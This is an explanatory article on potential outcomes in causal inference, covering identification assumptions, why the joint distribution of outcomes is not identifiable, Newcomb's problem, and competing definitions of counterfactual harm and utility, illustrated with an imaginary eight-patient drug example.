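# Potential outcomes, counterfactual harm and counterfactual utility

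## What potential outcomes are and what they assume

Potential outcomes are a notation that statisticians use to reason about cause and effect. For each action a that an agent could take, the variable Y(a) stands for what would happen if the agent took it. If a doctor can either treat a patient or leave them alone, the patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of treatment on that patient is the difference between the two. Researchers in medicine, economics and political science use the notation to define the effects they try to measure.

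Philosophers and decision theorists have also used potential outcomes to define harm and utility. Saying that a treatment harmed a patient seems to mean that the patient would have fared better without it, which compares the outcome with treatment, Y(1), to the outcome without it, Y(0). A utility function, the numerical score whose average an agent tries to maximize, can also depend on both outcomes, so that a death the doctor caused counts for more than one the doctor failed to prevent. Whether harm and utility should be defined this way is disputed, partly on ethical grounds and partly because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

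### Eight patients and two actions

Suppose a hospital has eight patients and one drug. Let Y be 1 if a patient is alive after a year and 0 if not. Let A be the action the doctor takes, 1 for giving the drug and 0 for withholding it. An observer who knew everything could fill in this table, whose patients are imaginary:

| Patient | Condition | Y(0), without drug | Y(1), with drug | Effect, Y(1) − Y(0) | Principal stratum |
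| :--- | :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :--- |
| Ana | mild | 1 | 1 | 0 | always survivor |
| Ben | mild | 1 | 1 | 0 | always survivor |
| Carla | mild | 1 | 0 | −1 | harmed |
| Dev | mild | 0 | 1 | +1 | responder |
| Esther | severe | 1 | 1 | 0 | always survivor |
| Farid | severe | 0 | 1 | +1 | responder |
| Grace | severe | 0 | 0 | 0 | never survivor |
| Hugo | severe | 0 | 0 | 0 | never survivor |

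The drug would save Dev and Farid, kill Carla and make no difference to the other five. Its average effect is the mean of the effect column, (1 + 1 − 1)/8, or one eighth. Subtracting the survival rate if no one takes the drug, four in eight, from the rate if everyone does, five in eight, gives the same number, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. A hospital can therefore estimate the average effect by estimating the two rates from different groups of people.

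A treatment can have an average effect of zero and still harm some people and help others. A table in Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) shows whether each of twenty members of Zeus's family would die with and without a heart transplant. Ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six of the twenty and save six others.

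Each of the two survival rates describes the marginal distribution of one potential outcome. The joint distribution describes the pairs of potential outcomes, which includes how often the same person would live without the drug and die with it. In the hospital's table, that is one person in eight, Carla. When the outcome has two values and there are two actions, four pairs are possible, and statisticians call the people who share a pair a principal stratum. The names in the last column follow Koch and Imai's *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2026). Other papers use different labels. For example, *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* calls the responders "protected".

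Now the doctor acts. Say Carla, Esther, Farid and Grace get the drug and the other four do not. A year later the hospital's file looks like this:

| Patient | Condition | Action taken | Y(0) | Y(1) |
| :--- | :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Ana | mild | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | mild | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Carla | mild | 1 | ? | 0 |
| Dev | mild | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Esther | severe | 1 | ? | 1 |
| Farid | severe | 1 | ? | 1 |
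| Grace | severe | 1 | ? | 0 |
| Hugo | severe | 0 | 0 | ? |

Each row is now missing one of its two entries. Every question mark is a counterfactual, the potential outcome under an action the doctor did not take. (Before the doctor chose, either entry in a row could still have become the observed one.) We no longer know any patient's stratum. Carla died after taking the drug, but we can't tell from the file whether the drug killed her or she would have died without it too. Two of the four treated patients and two of the four untreated patients survived, which suggests an effect of zero, but the true effect is one eighth.

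Trying both actions on the same person, one after the other, would not show the doctor both potential outcomes for a single unit. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of someone who has a headache, skips the aspirin and stays in pain, then takes an aspirin and feels better. The person before and the person after are two different units, each with two potential outcomes, one of which is missing. The headache might have gone away by itself at the later time. Treating the sequence as a comparison of Y(0) with Y(1) means assuming that the outcome without aspirin stays the same over time, which no observation can confirm.

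### What has to hold before data say anything about Y(a)

The first requirement is consistency: when the agent takes action a, the observed outcome Y equals Y(a). This assumption, unstated at the time, is why Ana's survival appears in the Y(0) column of the second table. Y(a) is the outcome that would occur if someone set the action to a, but many records come from people who chose the action themselves. The tutorial *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding and a child's weight at three months. A health service that wants to get every new mother to start breastfeeding might look at the weights of infants whose mothers chose to start. But mothers persuaded by the service may stop sooner or supplement more than mothers who started unprompted. If so, the recorded weights differ from the Y(1) that the service would bring about, even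 for the same mother and child.

A related problem arises when one label covers several actions. Y(1) has a single value only if action 1 has no hidden versions, or at least none that change the outcome. Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus would survive a transplant by one surgeon and die under another, in which case "Zeus's outcome with a transplant" is not well defined. Real transplant committees face the same problem because donor livers differ in quality, as *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out. A committee that predicts a patient's survival "with a transplant" from a mixture of good and poor livers may accept a poor one because of results from the good ones. The same paper treats going without a transplant as having only one version, which seems generous, since care on a waiting list surely varies too. Ding includes the absence of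 hidden versions in the meaning of consistency. Separating the two helps to identify which assumption fails, though they can be hard to tell apart in a given case.

The notation Y(a) also includes only one person's action. It therefore assumes no interference between units, which means that what happens to a patient does not depend on what the doctor does to other patients. Flu vaccination violates this assumption, because a person whose friends have had the shot is less likely to catch flu. If a health agency compares vaccinated with unvaccinated residents in a town where nearly everyone has had the shot, it will find few people ill in either group. It might conclude that the vaccine does little and stop buying it, and flu would return the next winter. The agency would have mistaken the effect of vaccinating one more person in a protected town for the effect of the whole programme. With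 interference, a person's outcome depends on everybody's actions, so eight patients with two possible actions each would have 2⁸ = 256 potential outcomes apiece. The usual conditions for learning effects from data may then no longer suffice, according to the review *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025). In 1980, the statistician Donald Rubin called the assumptions of no interference and no hidden versions, taken together, the stable unit treatment value assumption, usually shortened to SUTVA.

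Ignorability concerns how the agent came to act, whereas everything above concerns what Y(a) means. Let X be the covariates recorded about a patient before the action, such as whether the condition is mild or severe. The first part of ignorability is that, among patients with the same X, the action is independent of the potential outcomes. For example, whatever led the doctor to treat one mild patient and not another was unrelated to how either would respond. The second part, called overlap or positivity, is that every action has a positive probability at every value of X. A trial that assigns the drug by lottery satisfies both parts by design. Elsewhere the independence is an assumption, which Ding explains in terms of common causes. It holds if X includes everything that influences both the action and the outcome, and the remaining influences on the action are independent of the remaining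 influences on the outcome. It generally fails if even one common cause is unrecorded.

Doctors who act on information missing from the record are the standard way for it to fail. Ding takes an example from a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a small puncture:

| Patients | Success with open surgery | Success with puncture |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Smaller stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
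| Larger stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery does better than the puncture with both small and large stones, but worse overall. This is because large stones are harder to treat and mostly went to open surgery. Of patients with larger stones, 77 per cent had open surgery, against 24 per cent of those with smaller ones. If the surgeons had seen the size of each stone but not recorded it, an agent that learned from the file would have only the overall results in the bottom row and would recommend the puncture to everybody.

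Better clinical judgement makes the distortion worse. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom treatment lowers the outcome by about 0.5 on average. A perfect doctor, who knows the effect on each patient, treats exactly the patients whom treatment will not hurt. The average outcome is then 2.17 higher among treated patients than among untreated ones, and an analyst would conclude that a treatment that is harmful on average is excellent. When a doctor assigns treatment by flipping a coin, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

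A failure of overlap is easier to detect. If the hospital has never given the drug to anyone over eighty, an agent that recommends it to a patient of eighty-five is extrapolating from younger people. Analysts can find this gap by counting the treated patients in each age group. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* states that positivity, another name for overlap, is the only one of the assumptions that can be checked directly against the data. Ding calls the independence part of ignorability "fundamentally untestable", so a case for it has to come from knowledge of how the doctors made their decisions.

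### From the record to the survival rate under each action

Given these assumptions, we can derive the marginal distribution of each potential outcome, P(Y(a) = y), from the incomplete data. One example is the share of patients who would survive if all of them took the drug.

1. Split the patients by their covariates: P(Y(a) = y) = Σₓ P(Y(a) = y given X = x) P(X = x). This is the ordinary law of total probability. It needs Y(a) to have one value for each patient, which is where no interference and no hidden versions come in.

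2. Look only at those who in fact received a: P(Y(a) = y given X = x) = P(Y(a) = y given A = a, X = x). The two sides are equal by the independence part of ignorability. Overlap guarantees that there are patients with A = a at that x, without whom the right-hand side would have no meaning.

3. Replace the potential outcome by the observed one: P(Y(a) = y given A = a, X = x) = P(Y = y given A = a, X = x). This is consistency.

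Putting the steps together gives

P(Y(a) = y) = Σₓ P(Y = y given A = a, X = x) P(X = x).

The hospital can estimate every frequency on the right-hand side from its records. Epidemiologists call this calculation standardization. In the kidney-stone study, 51 per cent of the 700 patients had smaller stones and 49 per cent had larger ones. The formula gives a success rate of 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73%, about 83 per cent, if everyone had open surgery, and 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69%, about 78 per cent, if everyone had the puncture. The raw success rates were 78 per cent for open surgery and 83 per cent for the puncture, so standardization reverses the ranking. The new figures are right only if stone size was the only thing that influenced both the surgeons' choice of treatment and the result. We have to assume this because the study was not a randomised trial.

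Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the distribution of the observable data, together with the stated assumptions, determines its value. Koch and Imai state the definition in a form that is useful for proving that a quantity is not identifiable. In their version, a quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in any two complete descriptions of the population, potential outcomes included, that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observable data. One pair of such descriptions in which its value differs is enough to show that it is not identifiable, and a larger sample would not change that.

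### Why the joint distribution stays out of reach

Such a pair is easy to construct. Let the four mild patients, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, stand for a very large population of mild cases. Their joint distribution is:

| Mild patients, drug saves some and kills others | Y(1) = 1 | Y(1) = 0 | Total |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Y(0) = 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Y(0) = 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

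Here is another population, in which the drug does nothing to anyone:

| Mild patients, inert drug | Y(1) = 1 | Y(1) = 0 | Total |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Y(0) = 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Y(0) = 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

In a perfect randomised trial of either drug, however large, three quarters of treated patients and three quarters of untreated patients would survive. Yet with the first drug, a quarter of the patients would die if treated and live if untreated, while with the second, none would. The share of patients harmed is therefore not identifiable, but the two survival rates limit it to a range, which can be narrow or wide.

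The derivation fails for a joint probability such as P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0 given X = x). Ignorability, in the version that makes the action independent of the pair of outcomes, again lets us restrict to treated patients, which gives P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0 given A = 1, X = x). Consistency then lets us replace Y(1) with the observed Y, but Y(0) remains in the formula, and the file doesn't contain it for treated patients. If we restrict to untreated patients instead, Y(1) is missing. Consistency can't replace both outcomes because no group has both A = 0 and A = 1.

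Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in a 1923 Polish paper on farm trials, which appeared in English as Splawa-Neyman's *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990). Each crop variety has a potential yield on each plot of a field. Neyman imagined an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot, where drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others. The variance of the difference between two varieties' average yields then contains the term 2rσ₁σ₂/(m − 1), where m is the number of plots, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each variety's potential yield varies over the field, and r is the correlation between the two potential yields of the same plot. No experiment estimates r directly, because no plot grows both varieties at once, so Neyman advised setting it to 1, which makes the variance as large as it can be. Rubin extended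 the notation from randomised experiments to observational studies in 1974. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called the impossibility of observing both potential outcomes for the same unit the fundamental problem of causal inference. Not knowing the correlation only widened Neyman's margin of error, but anyone who defines harm by comparing Y(1) with Y(0) in the same patient needs the joint distribution.

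### Models that generate every potential outcome at once

One way to get a joint distribution is to assume a mechanism that produces it, such as a structural causal model. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) bases its measure of harm on this kind of model. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, a diagram without loops whose arrows show which variables directly cause which, and a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are random and independent of one another, and together their values determine the value of every variable in the model.

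In the hospital example, the outcome would be Y = f(a, e), with the patient's condition as another input where it matters. The noise e stands for everything else that affects survival, from the patient's genes to the events of the following year. Y(1) is f(1, e), the outcome when a is set to 1 regardless of the rule the doctor normally follows, and Y(0) is f(0, e), with the same e. A single draw of e therefore determines a whole row of the first table, including the unknown entries shown as question marks, and the distribution of e determines the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1). The model implies ignorability if the variables that influence both action and outcome are recorded, because the noise behind the doctor's choice is independent of the noise behind the patient's survival.

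For the mild patients, suppose e is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. If untreated patients die only when e = 4 and treated patients die only when e = 3, the function describes the drug that saves a quarter and kills a quarter. If patients die only when e = 4, treated or not, it describes the inert drug. Both functions give a survival rate of three quarters under each action, so outcome data cannot distinguish them. Choosing between them requires other information, such as knowledge of what the drug does in the body. Richens and colleagues therefore take the model as known when they define harm, and use upper bounds when it is not. The notation f(a, e) also implies that each patient has one fixed outcome under each action, including the action not taken, an assumption some statisticians reject.

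## The view that only the outcome of the chosen action matters

Many statisticians and decision theorists think that someone choosing an action doesn't need the joint distribution. They hold that an action's value depends only on the action itself and its likely results, so an agent can evaluate each action separately and then compare them. On this view, harming someone means choosing an action that gives them worse prospects than another action would. If this is right, a doctor doesn't need to know how many patients are like Carla, whom the drug would kill.

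A standard utility is a function u(a, Y(a)) of the action and its outcome. The action appears in the function because it can matter even when it has no influence on Y. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Philip Dawid, 2020) gives the example of an umbrella. Let Y be whether it rains, which doesn't depend on whether you take the umbrella. You get wet only if it rains and you left the umbrella at home, so how bad the rain is depends on what you did.

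The expected utility of giving the drug is the average of u(1, Y(1)). If we write it as a sum over all pairs of potential outcomes, it is

Σ u(1, y₁) P(Y(0) = y₀, Y(1) = y₁), summed over y₀ and y₁.

The utility does not depend on y₀, so we can first add up the probabilities of all the pairs that share the same y₁. Their total is P(Y(1) = y₁), which leaves

E[u(1, Y(1))] = Σ u(1, y₁) P(Y(1) = y₁), summed over y₁.

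The same steps work for every other action, so an agent needs only the marginal distribution of each potential outcome to rank the actions. Standardization gives these distributions under the assumptions of the previous section.

In the hospital with eight patients, suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and giving the drug lowers utility by c. A mild patient's expected utility is 3/4 without the drug and 3/4 − c with it, so the doctor withholds it. A severe patient's is 1/4 without the drug and 1/2 − c with it, so the doctor gives it if c is less than 1/4. The decision about mild patients is the same whether the drug saves a quarter of them and kills another quarter or does nothing.

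In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) identify the assumption about preferences that leads to standard utility. They start from the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the usual conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximizing an expected utility, and add a fifth, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. This axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two situations if the agent takes the same action for patients with the same covariates in both, and the outcome of that action has the same distribution, however much the outcomes of the other actions differ. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some standard utility represents them.

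### Savage's acts and Gibbard and Harper's conditionals

The idea that each action has its own outcome is also basic to decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage treated acts as functions from states of the world to outcomes. A state settles everything relevant that the agent is unsure about, so it determines the outcome of each available act. If s is the true state, act a leads to the outcome a(s), which Y(a) denotes. In a structural causal model, the noise e serves as the state. In the hospital example, if the doctor doesn't know which of the eight patients has come in, each row of the complete table is a state.

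A probability distribution over states therefore determines the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. But Savage's agent evaluates act a by the sum Σ P(s)u(a(s)), which uses only one column of the table. If we shuffled the entries of the Y(1) column among the patients, we would change whom the drug kills and whom it saves, but the expected utility of giving the drug would stay the same.

Savage's method goes wrong if the agent's choice influences the state. Consider a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and uses "will pass" and "will not pass" as the states. Studying is a waste of effort in both, so the student concludes that it is better not to study. This reasoning ignores that studying makes a pass more likely. Defining the states by potential outcomes avoids the problem. There are four kinds of student: those who would pass either way, those who would pass only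 if they studied, those who would pass only if they didn't, and those who would fail either way. Studying does not change which kind a student is, so these four can serve as the states.

Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory solves the problem differently, by weighting each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum presents it as an improvement on Savage's theory because it also applies when acts and states are probabilistically dependent.

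The two solutions correspond to the two quantities that Gibbard and Harper (1978) compared in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. The first weights each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual conditional, "if I did a, the outcome would be y". In the notation of potential outcomes this is P(Y(a) = y), so the first quantity is the expectation of a standard utility. The second uses P(Y = y given A = a), the probability of the outcome among cases in which the agent does a. Causal decision theorists maximize the first and evidential decision theorists the second. (Translating the conditional as Y(a) = y presupposes that there is a definite outcome the act would have, which Dawid doubts.)

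### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case in which the two quantities differ. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing B dollars, where B is either zero or a million. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

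Let Y be the money the agent gets. Then Y(one box) = B and Y(two boxes) = B + 1000. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about people of either kind:

| Opaque box, B | Y(one box) | Y(two boxes) | Effect of taking both | Share of one-boxers | Share of two-boxers |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| $0 | $0 | $1,000 | +$1,000 | 10% | 90% |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | +$1,000 | 90% | 10% |

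Taking both boxes makes everyone $1,000 richer than taking one would have. Yet on average, people who take one box leave with $900,000 and people who take both leave with $101,000. If half of all people take each option, half of the opaque boxes are full, so the mean of Y(one box) over everyone is $500,000 and the mean of Y(two boxes) is $501,000.

In statistical terms, this is a failure of ignorability. The character traits that the predictor detected influence both the person's choice and the contents of the opaque box, just as the size of a kidney stone influenced both the surgeon's choice and the result. Adjusting for the common cause removes the discrepancy. Among people whose opaque box is full, those who took both boxes have $1,000 more than those who took one, and the same is true among people whose opaque box is empty. In a randomised trial, where a coin toss that the predictor could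 not foresee decided each person's choice, the two-boxers would also have $1,000 more on average. With an infallible predictor, overlap would fail because nobody would take two boxes when the opaque one was full, and no amount of observation could show what happens in that case.

Causal decision theorists conclude that the agent should take both boxes. Such conflicts can also arise without a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a prisoner's dilemma between two isolated players in which cooperating has the higher expected utility when calculated with conditional probabilities, but not cooperating does when causal probabilities are used.

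Evidential decision theorists reply that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents their case in terms of an act's desirability, which is how good it would be to learn that one was going to perform it. Evidential theorists hold that a rational agent picks an act at least as desirable as any alternative. Causal theorists have to say that a rational agent sometimes picks a less desirable act, which sounds worse. They usually answer that most one-boxers were lucky enough to face a full box, and that each one-boxer left $1,000 behind.

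Another reply is that the conditionals can be read differently. Gibbard and Harper need the box to have the same contents whichever act the agent imagines. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that people often reason backwards from a supposed act to its past. If someone is obsessive about sleeping eight hours, we can truly say "if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten". Similarly, we could say that if a two-boxer had taken one box, the box would have been full. In the notation, B would then have its own potential values, B(one box) and B(two boxes), and the effect of taking both could be a large loss. *Two-boxing is irrational* allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate that they don't mean the conditional this way. But an evidential theorist can still ask why a rational agent should care about the stipulated conditional. Some critics accept the causal approach but object to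 basing it on conditionals. For instance, Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that counterfactuals sometimes fail to track causal relations.

This dispute is about which probabilities an agent should use for the outcome of a single action, and it does not separate standard utility from counterfactual utility. Under the joint distribution of potential outcomes in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes never leaves anyone worse off than taking one, so even someone with a strong aversion to causing losses could take both. In most medical decisions, the evidential and causal probabilities are also equal, because once a doctor has taken into account everything they know about a patient, they learn nothing more about the patient's health from their own choice. The rest of this section therefore uses P(Y(a) = y).

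### Dawid's argument that a choice never needs the joint distribution

Dawid (2000) argued in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* that reasoning about unrealised outcomes is unnecessary for working out the likely effects of an action, and potentially misleading. Dawid (2014) illustrates the argument with an example in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*. Suppose you have a headache and are considering taking two aspirins. Let Y be the logarithm of the time until the headache goes away. You have one probability distribution for Y if you take the aspirins, P₁, and another if you don't, P₀. You also have a loss function, L(y), which measures how bad each duration would be. In standard decision theory, you should take the aspirins if the average of L(Y) is lower under P₁ than under P₀, so these are the only two distributions you need, whatever the loss function.

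Before you choose, neither supposition is contrary to fact, so Dawid calls the two distributions hypothetical rather than counterfactual. There is only one outcome, Y, with two possible distributions. Splitting Y into Y(0) and Y(1) introduces a correlation between them that the decision does not require.

In Dawid's model, P₀ and P₁ are normal distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between Y(0) and Y(1). The individual effect Y(1) − Y(0) has mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Suppose aspirin lowers the mean by one standard deviation. If ρ is 1, it shortens every headache by the same proportion. If ρ is 0, it prolongs about 24 per cent of headaches, and if ρ is −1, about 31 per cent. P₀ and P₁ are the same in all three cases, so the decision whether to take the aspirins should be the same too.

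You may also be unsure of the means themselves. Perhaps you think that if μ₁ is high, μ₀ probably is too. Dawid shows that this dependence doesn't matter for the decision either, because the expected loss from taking aspirin involves only your beliefs about μ₁, and the expected loss from not taking it involves only your beliefs about μ₀. (It can matter while you are still learning, since data on untreated people may then tell you something about μ₁. With enough data on treated people, you can ignore this.)

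The argument assumes that the loss depends only on the action and its outcome. Someone who minds killing a patient more than failing to save one will reject that premise, and for them the joint distribution can change the decision. Dawid defends the premise on the grounds that people act in order to bring something about. When you decide whether to take the aspirins, you are choosing between two futures for your headache, and neither includes the headache you would have had otherwise.

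Dawid also restricts the argument to choices about the future. Courts often want to know whether a past action caused an injury. Dawid accepts that some counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable there, but warns that the answer can stay ambiguous however much data there is. The view is therefore compatible with comparing Y(1) and Y(0) after the fact, for example to assign blame, but rules out using that comparison to decide what to do.

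In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn defend the traditional approach in medicine and call the new approach proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others "dangerously misguided". The proposals they oppose include one for combining trials with observational records.

### Harm as a worse prospect

Doctors are supposed to do no harm, which seems to require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, offer a definition of harm that does without the comparison for individual patients. Let L be the relevant features of a patient, which are roughly the facts recorded before treatment for which we know whether the drug is better or worse on average. Treating a patient with features l is an interventionist harm if

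E[u(1, Y(1)) given L = l] < E[u(0, Y(0)) given L = l].

A randomised trial that records L can estimate both sides. The definition concerns a patient's prospects, so a patient can die of a treatment without suffering interventionist harm. If the drug costs nothing, Carla's prospects were the same with and without it, because three quarters of mild patients survive either way. The doctor who gave it to her therefore did her no interventionist harm, even though the drug killed her. If researchers discovered a blood marker that only patients like Carla have, giving the drug to someone with the marker would be an interventionist harm. Whether a treatment counts as harmful therefore depends on what people know, which is reasonable if the concept is meant to help doctors decide what to avoid, although it is strange if harm is something that happens to a patient's body.

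Sarvet and Stensrud argue that modern medical ethics already roughly follows this view. They cite Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, in which the duty not to harm includes a duty not to impose risks of harm, and a person acting under uncertainty violates that duty by departing from a standard of due care. Doctors accept a new treatment as meeting that standard if trials show that it does no worse on average than the old one. Such a treatment may still kill some patients who would have survived without it, yet a doctor who prescribes it has taken due care. So if "do no harm" means providing due care, it cannot mean never causing a death. One could reject that premise, though, and say that the doctor harmed the patient but is blameless for having taken due care.

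The strongest argument for the view is that rejecting it can lead to more deaths. Suppose the doctor has no record of which of the eight patients are mild and which are severe, and counts a death the drug causes as three times as bad as a death it could have prevented. Giving everyone the drug would save two patients and kill one. Because the one death counts three times, it outweighs the two patients saved, so the doctor withholds the drug and four of the eight die instead of three. Sarvet and Stensrud write that if policy-makers maximize a counterfactual utility, then "in general, more people will die". Any rule that departs from minimizing deaths can have this consequence, including a standard utility that takes the drug's price into account. But in that case the extra deaths come with some other benefit, such as money for other patients, whereas here the extra death only changes who dies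 and how.

A supporter of counterfactual utility can answer that deaths are not all equally bad. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that a patient will almost never learn which principal stratum they belong to, and so won't know how much utility a decision gave them. Nobody can check from outcomes alone whether a policy did well by that measure, either. They think this is a particular problem for governments, which would be imposing a policy on people who may not believe that these strata exist. They also question the asymmetry itself. Withholding the drug from Carla saves a life, and so does giving it to Farid. The first seems to deserve more weight only if we regard giving the drug as doing something and withholding it as doing nothing. An agent with a standard utility doesn't have to decide which action is the default. Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, though most of their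 arguments favour the interventionist one.

Interventionist harm also ranks any number of treatments consistently, because each treatment has a single expected utility. By contrast, comparisons by counterfactual harm can be circular, as in Sawant and Stensrud's example of three options for tuberculosis (*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, 2025). The interventionist ranking depends on the utility function, and in that example a suitable choice of utilities can put the three options in any order.

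### What standard utility can and cannot express

A doctor with a standard utility can still be cautious, most simply by attaching a cost to the action, as with c above. The cost can stand for money, pain or a general reluctance to intervene, but it has to suit the situation. Koch and colleagues consider two games of Russian roulette, one with a survival chance of 5/6 and the other of 6/7. If the cost attached to playing the safer game is more than 1/42 of the value of a life, an agent with this utility picks the more dangerous one.

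Another way is to include side effects in the outcome. Suppose that being alive and well is worth 1, being alive with lasting nausea 0.9 and being dead 0, and that the drug leaves every survivor nauseous. The expected utility of treating a mild patient falls to 0.675, compared with 0.75 for not treating them. For a severe patient, it is 0.45 with treatment and 0.25 without, so the doctor still treats the severe patients.

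Risk aversion depends on how utility grows with the outcome. Suppose an operation gives a patient twelve more years of life or none, with equal chances, while tablets give five years for certain. The operation gives more years on average, six against five. But if utility is the square root of the number of years, the expected utility is about 1.7 for the operation and 2.2 for the tablets, so the patient prefers the tablets. When the only outcomes are survival and death, risk aversion makes no difference, because the expected utility of an action then depends only on the probability of survival. Anyone who cares only about surviving therefore prefers the action with the higher survival rate.

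A doctor might also try to express "do no harm" by counting death after treatment as worse than death without it. Suppose survival is worth 1, death without the drug 0 and death after taking it −1. Treating a severe patient then has an expected utility of 0, compared with 1/4 for not treating, so the doctor withholds the drug from all four severe patients. But the drug wouldn't have harmed any of them, and it would have saved Farid. The penalty applies to every death after treatment, including those the treatment didn't cause.

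If the doctor treats both Carla and Grace and both die, any standard utility assigns the same value, u(1, 0), to each death, although the drug killed Carla and made no difference to Grace. A utility that weights the two deaths differently has to depend on Y(0) as well. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) make the same point in *Russian roulette*, where they note that a utility that counts killing a patient as worse than failing to save one depends on potential outcomes that did not occur.

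The limitation applies to whole populations too. Every standard utility that depends only on treatment and survival gives the inert drug the same value as the drug that saves some mild patients and kills as many others. Someone who thinks a hospital should prefer the inert drug, even at the same price and with the same side effects, has to reject standard utility. Its defenders would reply that there is no reason to prefer either drug, because a mild patient has a 75% chance of surviving the year with either one and will not find out afterwards whether the drug changed the outcome.

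## The view that harm is a shortfall from a default action

Someone who prefers the inert drug to the drug that saves some mild patients and kills as many others can justify the preference by saying that the second drug harms people. Philosophers call the idea behind this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. An action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not done it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. Joel Feinberg defended an influential version in 1986, and Klocksiem defends the account against more recent objections in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012).

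Some accounts of harm use a different comparison, and others use none. In *Harm*, Rabenberg mentions historical views, which compare a person's state with their earlier state, and the view of the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, for whom a harm is a condition severely at odds with a person's will. Historical views give odd results in medicine. If a drug slows a fatal disease without stopping it, the patient is worse off after a year than before, even though the drug did them good. Views without a comparison have trouble accounting for harm to people who are doing well. Richens and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings. The thief has harmed the winner, even though the winner is still rich and so not in a bad condition.

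Klocksiem discusses several objections to the counterfactual account, including these three. First, a surgeon who cuts someone open to remove a diseased appendix leaves them better off on balance, so the account implies no overall harm, although the cut seems to be a harm. Second, someone who decides not to give you a present leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, but most people wouldn't call that harm. Third, if an action determines who will be born, the people born have no outcome under the alternative to compare their lives with (Derek Parfit's non-identity problem).

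"Otherwise" is also ambiguous when there are more than two options. Alastair Norcross concludes that an act harms someone only relative to a stated alternative, so the same act can be worse for them than one option and better than another. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston defends the ordinary view that an act can harm someone without qualification. The statistical version is consistent with Norcross's view because it measures harm relative to a default action, such as no treatment or standard care, which someone has to choose.

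### Harm after the event and harm in prospect

To turn the account into a formula, Richens and colleagues measure how well off a person is by that person's own utility function. Let d be the default action. Suppose the agent took action a for a person with covariates x, and the outcome was y. The counterfactual harm is

h(a, x, y) = E[max{0, u(d, Y(d)) − u(a, y)} given A = a, X = x, Y = y].

The agent has seen y but not Y(d), so it averages over the values Y(d) might have had. Taking the maximum with zero removes the cases in which the person would have done no better under the default. The counterfactual benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped:

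b(a, x, y) = E[max{0, u(a, y) − u(d, Y(d))} given A = a, X = x, Y = y].

In the hospital with eight patients, let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no drug. Three patients, Carla, Grace and Hugo, would die if they took the drug. Of these three, only Carla would have lived without it. If a doctor who can't tell the eight apart gives the drug to one of them at random and the patient dies, the counterfactual harm is therefore one third.

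Before acting, the agent doesn't know y either, so it averages h over the possible outcomes. The drug's expected harm is 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8, Carla's share of the patients. Its expected benefit is 2/8, Dev and Farid's combined share. When only survival matters, expected harm is the joint probability P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0).

Benefit minus harm is 1/8, the drug's average effect. Richens and colleagues prove that the same holds for any utility function and any default:

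expected benefit − expected harm = E[u(a, Y(a))] − E[u(d, Y(d))].

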